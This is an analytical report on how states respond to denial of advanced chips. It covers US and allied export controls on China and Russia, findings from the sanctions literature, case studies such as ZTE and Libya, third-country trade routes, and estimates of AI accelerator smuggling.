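# How States Respond When Denied Advanced Chips: Concession, Substitution, Retaliation and the Risk of War

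## What is chip denial, and what can a target do about it?

Chip denial means stopping a state from getting semiconductor chips, the machines that make them, or the computing power the chips supply. Governments do it mostly through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to listed buyers or countries without a licence. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have used these controls to cut Russia off from most chips and China off from the most advanced ones. The literature on sanctions calls the state that imposes such a measure the sender and the state it is imposed on the target. A target may concede, find the goods elsewhere, retaliate through trade, or go to war. Its choice depends a good deal on what it has lost and what the sender wants from it.

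### How a chip gets made, and who can stop it

Engineers first design a chip by arranging its transistors with specialised software. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work, has 80 billion of them. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, dominate the market for this software. The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. There, machines coat a disc of silicon with thin films, project the pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat these steps for each layer.

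The projecting step, lithography, limits how small the features on a chip can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the research site MacroPolo. The industry labels each generation of chipmaking in nanometres. The labels no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process and usually a more powerful chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its dataset *AI Chip Components* that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC holds the vast majority of world capacity at 5 and 3 nanometres.

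An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that data centres use to train and run AI models, also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Advanced packaging sets the processor and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together, and TSMC controls nearly all of this capacity as well. Supply is tight even for favoured customers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of both the packaging and the memory, by value, in 2025.

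Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage of production where buyers depend on one or a few suppliers they cannot quickly replace. Most of the suppliers are not American, but Washington reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced foundry uses some. Where the rule does not apply, the United States has had to persuade its allies. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands brought their own controls closer to the American ones, though gaps remain. The Dutch government requires licences to sell China ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines and to service those already there, but it can grant these licences, and ASML may still sell China its older models.

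### Commodity chips and AI accelerators

A cruise missile or attack drone needs microcontrollers, memory, power regulators and satellite-navigation receivers, many of which are also used in cars and washing machines. It does not need a 3-nanometre processor. Investigators who took apart Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine found ordinary Western components. These are old designs that often cost a few dollars and are stocked by distributors worldwide. A single smartphone holds twenty to forty chips, most of them older types, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Circuit* notes. China alone now accounts for about half of world capacity for these older chips, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Nobody can therefore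 effectively deny China commodity chips, and anyone trying to deny them to Russia has to contend with Chinese sales.

A handful of companies design AI accelerators, and one foundry makes nearly all of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips cost over $300,000 on the black market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) restates the usual argument that governments can control this kind of computing power because of three properties. Large training runs draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, suppliers can exclude a buyer, and anyone can count the operations a chip performs. A five-dollar microcontroller has none of these properties to a useful degree. Ansari adds that the concentration of chipmaking that lets suppliers exclude buyers is already weakening.

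Denying commodity chips also does damage sooner than denying accelerators. An army at war uses up its missiles, and every replacement needs new chips. If the supply stops, output falls once the factory has used up its stock, unless engineers can redesign the weapon around other parts. The damage reaches the battlefield within months. Installed accelerators keep working for years, so a ban at first only slows the growth of the target's computing power, and with it growth in the size of the models its firms can train and the number of users and agents they can serve. This mainly affects the target's position in the next decade. Any military loss comes later and is harder to measure, since it depends on how useful AI turns out to be in war, intelligence and research. The distinction is not perfect, because accelerators also run models that armed forces use today.

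### The controls since 2019

The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, lists the main steps against China with their dates in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). The table shows them alongside the controls on Russia. The Entity List, which appears in several rows, is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence.

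| Date | Target | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Commerce puts the Chinese telecoms company on the Entity List. |
| May 2020 | Huawei | Commerce extends the foreign direct product rule to any foundry that makes chips for Huawei with American tools. |
| February 2022 | Russia | As Russia invades Ukraine, Washington restricts chips and other electronics for the whole country, including foreign-made ones; the EU, Japan and others adopt similar rules. |
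| October 2022 | China | Commerce restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, for China as a whole. |
| October 2023 | China | Commerce closes the gap through which Nvidia had sold slightly weaker versions of its barred chips. |
| December 2024 | China | Commerce adds high-bandwidth memory and more machines, and lists 140 more organisations. |
| January 2025 | Worldwide | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system meant to keep China from computing power in third countries. The Trump administration announces in May that it will drop the rule. |
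| September 2025 | China | Commerce extends its restrictions to any firm that listed companies own by half or more (the affiliates rule). |
| November 2025 | China | Commerce suspends the affiliates rule for a year as part of a trade truce. |
| January 2026 | China | Commerce stops refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips as a matter of course and reviews each case. |
| November 2026 | China, through third countries | Commerce requires licences for some remote access to advanced chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

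US chip controls mostly tightened until the end of 2024, with some exceptions. From 2020, for example, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales to Huawei for 4G mobile networks while blocking sales for 5G. Since January 2025, policy has changed direction every few months, largely because of trade talks. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the administration as using export controls more as a tool of foreign policy and less as one kept mainly for national security. Congress, by contrast, has pushed for tighter controls. In July 2026 senators prepared to add three bills tightening controls on China to the annual defence act, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

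The truce expires on 10 January 2027. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) noted that the November rule came only days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A planner in Beijing has to assume that American policy could tighten or loosen within a year.

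### Pressure for a concession, and pressure to stay ahead

Senders restrict trade either to coerce a target or to deny it certain goods. In coercion, the sender names behaviour it dislikes, restricts trade to punish it, and offers to lift the restriction if the behaviour stops. In denial, the sender wants to keep the target from getting the goods, and the policy works if it does that, whether or not the target changes its behaviour.

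The Chinese telecoms company ZTE faced coercive chip denial in 2018, as CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* recounts. ZTE had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran, in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty, paid a $1.2 billion fine, and then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 Washington barred it from buying American chips. Production stopped, and within months a profitable company faced bankruptcy. President Trump then rescued it at the personal request of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The ban responded to a specific grievance and could be lifted. Syria is a looser example, because Washington eased its export controls there in September 2025 after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, not conceded.

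According to CSIS, American policy before October 2022 let China advance while keeping it some years behind, and officials raised the permitted level of chip performance every few years. The Biden administration meant to hold that level fixed. If the best chips double in performance every two years and the permitted level stays the same, they will be four times ahead of it after four years and sixteen times after eight, without any further decision by the United States. (The Trump administration has since raised the level by allowing sales of the H200, which belongs to the same family as the H100 that the 2022 rules barred.) CSIS says American officials had concluded that China would pursue independence in chips whatever they did, so they stopped trying to dissuade it and tried to make the effort fail. Western governments similarly aimed to delay the Soviet bloc with their Cold War embargo.

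A policy of this kind is aimed at China's capability. To satisfy it in full, China would have to stop building an advanced chip industry or agree to remain behind in AI, and it is hard to imagine the government of any large power accepting that. A narrower bargain is conceivable, in which China gets the chips and promises to keep them out of military hands, but compliance would be hard to check. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, and that American officials have had difficulty inspecting the buyers they license. On the Chinese side, according to CSIS, ZTE's near-collapse and the measures that followed had convinced leaders before 2021 that they could never rely on the United States for chips. If they were right, a concession would only restore a supply that the next administration could cut again.

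The distinction has blurred since 2025, because Washington has begun to bargain with controls it designed for denial. It suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China's promise to suspend its own new export-control regime. Some former US officials object that US officials had always refused to bargain over such controls. China set aside only a countermeasure, however, and continued the chip programme and military plans that had prompted the American controls.

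The allies' controls on Russia combined denial with a demand. They wanted to keep parts from Russia's weapons factories, and they also wanted Russia to stop the invasion. Russia therefore has a concession it could offer, which is to end the invasion.

### What a target can do

A target can respond in four broad ways. Accommodation means changing policy to give the sender at least part of what it wants. Substitution means replacing the denied goods through third countries, home production, or methods that need fewer of them. Retaliation means harming the sender by economic or legal means. Finally, the target can use force against the sender, one of its allies, or a place that holds the denied goods.

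States rarely choose just one response. In the months after the October 2022 export controls, China brought a case at the World Trade Organization, considered a subsidy package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), and later opened a security review of Micron. This looked mild at the time. According to CSIS, that was because most of the response had begun four years earlier, after the ZTE case, when Chinese firms started to stockpile chips and equipment well beyond their needs and the state turned its subsidies toward replacing foreign suppliers. One senior American official told CSIS that, in terms of effort, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" before the October rules. This makes the effect of the controls hard to judge. China would have tried to build much of what it has built since 2022 anyway, so only the difference can be attributed to the controls.

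The courses also affect one another. A target with good substitutes can wait, and has less reason to concede. Retaliation can win relief that would otherwise have required concessions, as the exchange over the affiliates rule suggests. A target may even turn down relief to protect its substitutes, as Beijing has done by holding up H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. No state has yet gone to war over chips. Russia was already fighting when the 2022 controls were imposed, and China has kept to trade and legal measures. The fear is that a target might go to war if the milder courses fail. If no concession it could bear to make would satisfy the sender, home production lags, and retaliation brings no relief, its position gets worse the longer it waits.

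## When do sanctioned states give in?

Sanctioned states give in about a third of the time according to the best-known count, but less than one time in twenty according to a recount of its earlier cases. Most of the gap comes from how each study defines success. Neither study was designed to measure a policy like the chip controls on China, so applying either figure to those controls requires care.

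### The dispute over success rates

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) scores 174 sanctions episodes from 1914 to 2000 on two scales of 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success, which includes cases where the sender got only part of what it wanted but sanctions helped substantially. By this standard, 34 per cent of attempts succeeded. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time, compared with about 30 per cent for attempts to weaken a target's armed forces or force a major change of policy.

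An earlier edition of the same study claimed that sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined all 40 with a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation could be more credible. Only five cases passed. Pape attributed 18 of the others to military force, including coups and assassinations, and found no real concession in eight. Another six were commercial disputes, and he could not decide the remaining three. Most of the five that passed were minor. In one, the Soviet Union released six British nationals it had accused of spying.

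Pape's test tends to credit force over sanctions, though. When a concession follows soon after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. He therefore attributes the Anglo-French retreat from Suez in 1956 to Soviet nuclear threats, while many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on the pound. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that sanctions seldom win major concessions alone, but they want to credit sanctions for helping. Pape wants to know whether sanctions can replace force, and his stricter count is the better guide to that question, even if he is wrong about Suez.

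The later dataset in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) also includes threats that senders never had to carry out. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 ended without sanctions. Nearly half of all the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would leave out. The success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success, since in a settlement the sender usually gives something up too.

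| Count | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | Sender at least partly achieves its aim, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | Target makes a significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | Target gives in wholly or partly | 37.5% of cases with a known outcome |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | As above, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 56% of cases with a known outcome |

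The larger dataset records what the target did but not why, so it does not settle the argument with Pape. Another dataset, which Schneider helped to compile, covers 326 threatened and imposed sanctions by the EU, the UN and the United States. It shows no growth in overall success between 1989 and 2015.

The chip controls on China fit awkwardly into all of these counts. Pape excludes strategic embargoes, which ban specific critical goods, because they aim to deny a state those goods rather than coerce it. Hufbauer and colleagues include them, and report success in 9 of 29 attempts to impair a target's military potential. But that group includes both world wars, and a country that loses a war has not conceded to an embargo. The 31 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance that China will give in.

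### Why adversaries concede less than allies

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with a pair of cases in which the far weaker economic pressure produced the larger concession. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, almost every country stopped trading with it. Iraq lost about half its pre-war national product and still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. A year later the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the next election, and the new government agreed to a freeze.

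Drezner explains when states give in by treating a sanctions dispute as a sequence of choices. One state, the sender, threatens to cut off some trade unless another, the target, meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender has to carry out the threat or back down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so each compares what it would lose in a standoff with what it would lose by giving way.

A target that expects more disputes with the sender also worries that the sender will use whatever it gains now as leverage later, and that giving in once will invite more demands. The same expectation makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions, because it will accept some losses to weaken a likely opponent.

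A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *k* be the weight each state puts on the other's gains and losses, which rises with the expectation of future conflict. Let *T* be the cost of a standoff to the target and *S* its cost to the sender. The sender will carry out its threat only if *kT* is larger than *S*. The target loses *T* by refusing, but takes some comfort, *kS*, from the sender's loss. If it gives up something worth *x* to both, it loses *x* and also suffers *kx* from the sender's gain. The most it will concede is therefore:

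*x* = (*T* − *kS*) / (1 + *k*)

Suppose a standoff costs the target 10.

| | Ally (*k* = 0.25) | Adversary (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff costs the sender 2 | Target concedes up to 7.6 | Target concedes up to 4 |
| Standoff costs the sender 8 | Sender makes no threat | Target concedes up to 1 |

These results fit Drezner's prediction that senders impose sanctions more readily on adversaries than on allies, even when this does the senders serious harm, but that adversaries concede less.

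Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked in 46 per cent of cases where relations had been cordial and 19 per cent where they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Other factors may explain the difference. Allies trade more with each other, so they have more to lose. They are also more often democracies, and The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* reports the view that democracy makes them give in. Sanctions worked more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (28 per cent). When Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for several factors at once, they found only modest support for either explanation.

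### Threats and the cases that disappear

If a target would rather concede than suffer sanctions, and believes the sender is serious, it should concede before the sanctions start. The remaining targets prefer to hold out or think the sender is bluffing, so the sanctions that are imposed mostly involve hard cases. Suppose a sender threatens 100 states. Sixty concede at once, and eight of the other 40 concede after sanctions begin. The policy has worked 68 times, but counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20 per cent.

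In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for concessions made before sanctions were imposed. He studied 195 disputes in which the United States pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law makes such threats public, so researchers can count them. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7 per cent of the disputes that ended with a threat and in 41.7 per cent of those that went on to sanctions. The gap was widest for labour standards, with concessions in 58 per cent of disputes that ended with a threat and none of those that went on to sanctions, though only seven labour disputes reached that stage. For environmental rules, the rates were 92 per cent after threats alone and 53 per cent after sanctions.

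These were fairly small demands, and Pape would not count the trade disputes as sanctions. Drezner answers that easier demands should raise the success rate both before and after sanctions begin, so they do not explain why the two rates differ. That is a fair reply, but the difference may be smaller in other data. Morgan and colleagues, using their looser definition, count 262 successes before sanctions began and 314 after. That is roughly 46 per cent of the cases that ended at the threat stage and 37 per cent of those that reached sanctions.

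Threatening sanctions more often would not necessarily win a sender more concessions, because the targets that gave way early were different from those that did not. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats worked better when the target expected a higher economic cost. Threats outperformed imposed sanctions when the two states had close diplomatic ties and the sender was a democracy. Close ties help a target judge whether the sender means it, and a democratic leader who backs down may be punished politically at home. Weber argues in a doctoral dissertation that American threats are more credible than European ones because a US president can act quickly, and that the cases in which Washington actually imposes sanctions are therefore harder.

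Threatening chip controls also has a practical drawback. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out that firms respond to a threat of sanctions by stockpiling materials and looking for other suppliers. This is tolerable if the sender wants a concession, but it undermines the policy if the sender wants the target to go without the goods. The paper also shows why a government might impose sanctions without trying to bargain first. In its two-period model, sanctions waste resources and a government never gains from them in the last period, but it can gain from them in the first if they improve its bargaining position in the second. The American controls of October 2022 look more like this model than like Drezner's game. Washington imposed them without first naming a demand and waiting for an answer, so China had no opportunity to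 give way at the threat stage.

### ZTE and South Korea

ZTE gave in two months after losing access to American chips. In June 2018, it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept US-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July.

Drezner's theory explains the outcome well, but ZTE was an easy case. A standoff would have destroyed the company, while the United States would have lost some chip sales. ZTE was also not a state, so it did not have to consider whether accepting new managers and a large fine would weaken China in the next dispute with Washington. The terms specified exactly what it had to do to get its chips back. Even then the relief was insecure, because the Senate voted in June to restore the ban, and Congress dropped the measure only when the two chambers settled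 the final text of the defence bill. The Chinese government, which did have to think about the next dispute, took the episode as a reason to stop depending on American chips.

Japan's dispute with South Korea is a harder test. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean firms needed to make chips and displays: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides. Exporters had to apply for a licence for each contract. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but most observers outside the Japanese government linked the move to an earlier South Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate people they had used as forced labour before 1945.

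South Korea did not give way. President Moon Jae-in declared that the country would never again lose to Japan. His government complained to the World Trade Organization, threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement, and paid firms to develop their own materials. Chip production continued, partly because Japan kept granting licences. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed that a South Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, should pay the victims, and Japan lifted the controls that month.

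This looks like a concession, but it would probably fail Pape's test, because it came almost four years later, after South Korean firms had adjusted, and from a president who wanted closer ties with Japan for security reasons. Drezner's defenders could point out that South Korea and Japan are allies of the United States but not of each other, and that the memory of colonial rule made any retreat look like the first of many. They could add that licences kept the cost of a standoff low. Both points are reasonable, but defenders of the theory can explain away any friend that refuses to concede if they may decide afterwards that it had expected conflict. Walentek and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring closeness in advance from formal alliances. On such a measure, though, Japan and South Korea are only two steps apart, through Washington, which suggests that either the measure or the theory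 misses something important.

### Libya

Libya is the best-known case of an adversary that made a large concession. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 to make it surrender two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Pape wrote in 1997 that an oil boycott could plausibly achieve this. Libya handed the men over in 1999 without an oil boycott. Secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons began in March 2003, and in December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year.

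Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began in the same month as the talks, with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programmes. In October 2003 Western governments also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, knew they had evidence of its nuclear programme. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in earlier talks for the Clinton administration, replied that Libya had already offered to give up its weapons programmes in 1999. By then Libya badly wanted foreign investment in its oil industry. Hufbauer and colleagues also stress the promise of sanctions relief, which made it easier for Libya to comply.

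The 1999 offer makes it hard to believe that the invasion of Iraq was the main cause, though the invasion and the seized ship may well have hurried the final decision. Sanctions seem to have brought Libya into negotiations. Agreement was also easier because the nuclear programme had little value. Libya was years from a bomb, and much of the equipment was still in crates. Gaddafi could give up the programme, keep his government and sell more oil.

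Libya's 2003 disarmament deal looked much worse in 2011, when NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising and rebels killed him in October. NATO was acting under a UN resolution to protect civilians, not reopening the weapons dispute, but this would hardly reassure another ruler in the same position. North Korea's government said at the time that the deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. It is hard to prove that a nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, but other governments could see that the West's 2003 promises had not protected him.

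### What could China or Russia concede?

China could offer a lot without affecting its chip industry. It could buy more American goods, let inspectors check how companies use imported chips, or ease its own export controls, as it did in the 2025 truce. Such offers might win licences or a delay, but they would not remove the reason for the controls, which is American concern about China's future AI and military power.

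A concession large enough to address that concern would be dangerous for China in the way Drezner describes. It would also be hard to reverse. If China ran down its chip programme, engineers would leave, suppliers would close and the country would lose years of practice, while the United States could restore its controls by publishing a new rule. An H-Diplo/ISSF commentary on American coercion summarises a relevant argument by the political scientist Todd Sechser, that targets resist powerful states because those states cannot credibly promise to stop at one demand.

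Washington could make its side of a deal more credible by giving relief that it cannot take back. A large shipment of accelerators would be worth more to Beijing than a promise of future licences, but it would also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny. Washington would have less reason to refuse chipmaking machines, which are easier to control after sale because they need foreign parts and servicing. But China would trust that relief less, because it could lose the parts and servicing in the next dispute.

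Russia's obvious concession would be to end the war in Ukraine, but past cases offer little hope that sanctions would achieve this. Hufbauer and colleagues found no successes against antagonistic targets when the sender wanted to stop a minor military adventure or win a major change such as the surrender of territory, though there were few cases. An essay in Cato Unbound observed that earlier sanctions had hurt the Russian economy without any prospect of dislodging Russia from Crimea.

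Russia also has reason to doubt that compliance would bring quick relief. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union to press it to let Jews and others emigrate. Russia allowed free emigration in the early 1990s, but Congress did not repeal the restriction for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. Chip controls could last just as long. After a ceasefire Russia would want to rebuild its missile stocks, and Ukraine's allies would fear that it meant to use them. The allies might lift restrictions on banks or energy as part of a settlement and still have good reason to keep chips out of Russian weapons factories.

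## How do denied chips and computing power arrive through third countries?

Denied chips mostly reach the target country through ordinary traders. A distributor sells parts to a company in Hong Kong or Dubai, and after several more sales they arrive in Russia. By 2023 Russia was spending almost as much on the most sensitive goods as it had before the invasion. AI accelerators have reached China in much the same way through Malaysia and Singapore. The number smuggled in is probably in the hundreds of thousands, far fewer than American firms buy openly. Chinese firms have also rented accelerators in foreign data centres, which most lawyers considered legal until November 2026.

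### Who undercuts sanctions, and why

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) examines more than sixty years of American sanctions and concludes that other countries were the main reason the sanctions failed. Some governments let their companies trade with the target for profit, since those companies can sell more at higher prices once the sanctioning country's firms have left. Others want the target to survive for political reasons and may give it aid or trade with it at a loss, as the Soviet Union did when it sold Cuba cheap oil and overpaid for its sugar.

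Profit-seekers are more common than political helpers, since few governments will pay year after year to support another state's economy. They tend to be trading economies that already do business with the target. They are often the sender's allies, while political helpers are more often its rivals. An ally can buy the sender's goods freely, and its government expects the sender to value the alliance too much to punish it. Dubai, for example, became a main channel for goods to Iran even though the United Arab Emirates hosts American forces.

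Applied to chips, the theory predicts that Russia would buy through commercial hubs such as Turkey and the Emirates, and above all through China, which has both commercial and political motives to help. China does not need aid from other states, so it would rely on commercial hubs, most of them friendly to Washington. The theory also suggests that a supplier motivated by profit would charge as much as the buyer will pay and leave when the penalties exceed its margin, while one motivated by politics would keep supplying at a fair price.

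Chip denial is better judged by how many chips reach the target and what the target pays for them than by whether the target concedes. Early studies judged sanctions by concession.

### Russia's chip supply since 2022

Since Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, researchers have worked from customs records of individual shipments. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to track 45 categories of goods that the sanctioning countries consider most important for weapons. Imports of these goods fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered. In the first ten months of 2023 Russia bought $8.77 billion of them, 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Monthly imports of a wider set of components for its arms industry were still 28.8 per cent below the pre-sanctions level in 2023.

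Russia's chip imports recovered fastest. The Kyiv School of Economics, where several of these researchers work, estimated that Russia imported $2.5 billion of semiconductors in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. Imports had dropped steeply in the spring of 2022, and part of the annual increase came from higher prices.

The trade moved where Early's theory would suggest. Emirati exports of microchips to Russia rose from $1.6 million in 2021 to $24.3 million in 2022, according to the Free Russia Foundation. The Financial Times found that Turkey, a NATO member, sent Russia and its neighbours $158 million of the 45 priority goods in the first nine months of 2023, about three times as much as a year earlier. These sums are small compared with the trade through China and Hong Kong. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in 2024 that China supplied about 90 per cent of Russia's imported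 microelectronics.

Many of those parts only passed through China. Companies from the sanctioning countries had designed or made almost half of the priority goods that Russia imported in 2023, often in factories outside their home countries. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had by then catalogued 2,797 foreign parts from Russian weapons. American companies accounted for 72 per cent of these parts, all companies from the sanctioning countries, including American ones, for 95 per cent, and Chinese companies for 4 per cent. The catalogue covers only parts that investigators could recover and identify, and Russia may have imported some of them before the war. But Ukrainian experts who took the weapons apart found no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western parts with Russian or Chinese ones.

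The controls also did not stop Russia from making more weapons. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023. Production might have risen further without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much.

The import figures also overstate the recovery, because they measure spending and prices had risen. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the average price of export-controlled goods sold by China to Russia rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same goods sold to other countries rose 9 per cent. If Russia spent 10 per cent less and paid 50 per cent more for each part, it would get 40 per cent fewer parts, while fighting a war that uses far more of them than peacetime production did. Some of the price increase may reflect a shift to better products, so the loss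 in quantity is uncertain.

In December 2023 Washington threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024. Large Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, and traders turned to small regional banks and middlemen. Trade through China continued, but at a higher cost.

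Customs studies lag well behind the war, so recovered weapons give a better idea of recent supply. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched in one night in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign-made parts, nearly all of them in the drones. He named American, European, Japanese, Taiwanese and Chinese makers. More than three and a half years after the controls began, Russia could still get enough foreign electronics to use that many in one night.

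### What China makes for Russia, Iran and North Korea

China also sells Russia things that Chinese companies make themselves. Blinken put China's share of Russia's imported machine tools at 70 per cent. Reuters reported in 2024 that a Russian state company was building a long-range attack drone, the Garpiya, with Chinese engines and parts, and had made more than 2,500 in a year. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a new Russian decoy drone whose parts were all Chinese. Chinese electronics can replace Western ones more easily in cheap drones, which can use a flight controller from a hobby drone, than in a cruise missile designed around a particular American processor.

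Beijing denies arming either side and says that it controls exports of goods with military uses. The 87 per cent increase in Chinese firms' prices suggests that they are seeking profit rather than trying to help Russia. But the Chinese government has allowed the trade to continue through years of American and European sanctions on the companies involved, and a government that cared only about money might have stopped it. Most likely, the firms want profit and the government prefers that Russia not lose.

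Other sanctioned states use some of the same suppliers. The US Treasury has repeatedly sanctioned companies in mainland China and Hong Kong for sending drone parts to Iran. North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006, yet Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. About three-quarters carried the brands of US-based companies, and markings on the parts showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. The investigators did not establish how the parts reached North Korea. China accounts for more than 90 per cent of the country's recorded trade, so it is the most likely route.

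If North Korea can put a recent American-branded chip into a missile, an absolute ban on commodity chips is almost certain to fail against a state that borders China. Denying the chips can still raise the target's costs and slow its production.

### How many AI accelerators has China smuggled?

Accelerators are harder to smuggle because they are expensive, come from few companies and work best in large numbers. Even so, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate press estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At about $45,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is some 22,000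 chips, or nearly 90,000 a year, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newer analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a considerably higher estimate: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is 750,000 to 1 million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. For comparison, OpenAI's data-centre campus at Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 1.2 gigawatts.

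Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a gap in the trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, even if it came through Malaysia. The gap therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China indirectly, but the same customs code also covers ordinary servers, which are legal. To distinguish these from restricted servers, they looked at prices. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

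This is good evidence that AI servers enter China through South-East Asia, but weaker evidence that all of them are contraband. Washington has allowed some Nvidia chips into China under licence, including the H200 since January 2026, following the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A licensed AI server would look just as expensive in the customs data. Beijing has held up H200 imports, which makes it less likely that the servers recorded in 2026 were licensed, but does not rule it out. SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources and on a supply model that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check the 1.5-gigawatt total.

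American prosecutors have brought a growing number of cases. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the first and fifth in the table. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the fourth. The last comes from CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026), and the Justice Department announced the other two. The defendant in the Houston case pleaded guilty. The other rows report what prosecutors alleged.

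| Date | Who | Goods and route |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals in the Los Angeles area | Nvidia chips sent through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025 |
| November 2025 | Four people charged in Florida | About 400 A100 chips shipped to China through third countries, and attempts to ship newer ones |
| December 2025 | The owner of a Houston company | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips exported or nearly exported |
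| 2026 | Three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro | Servers diverted to China, with non-working replicas left for inspectors to find |
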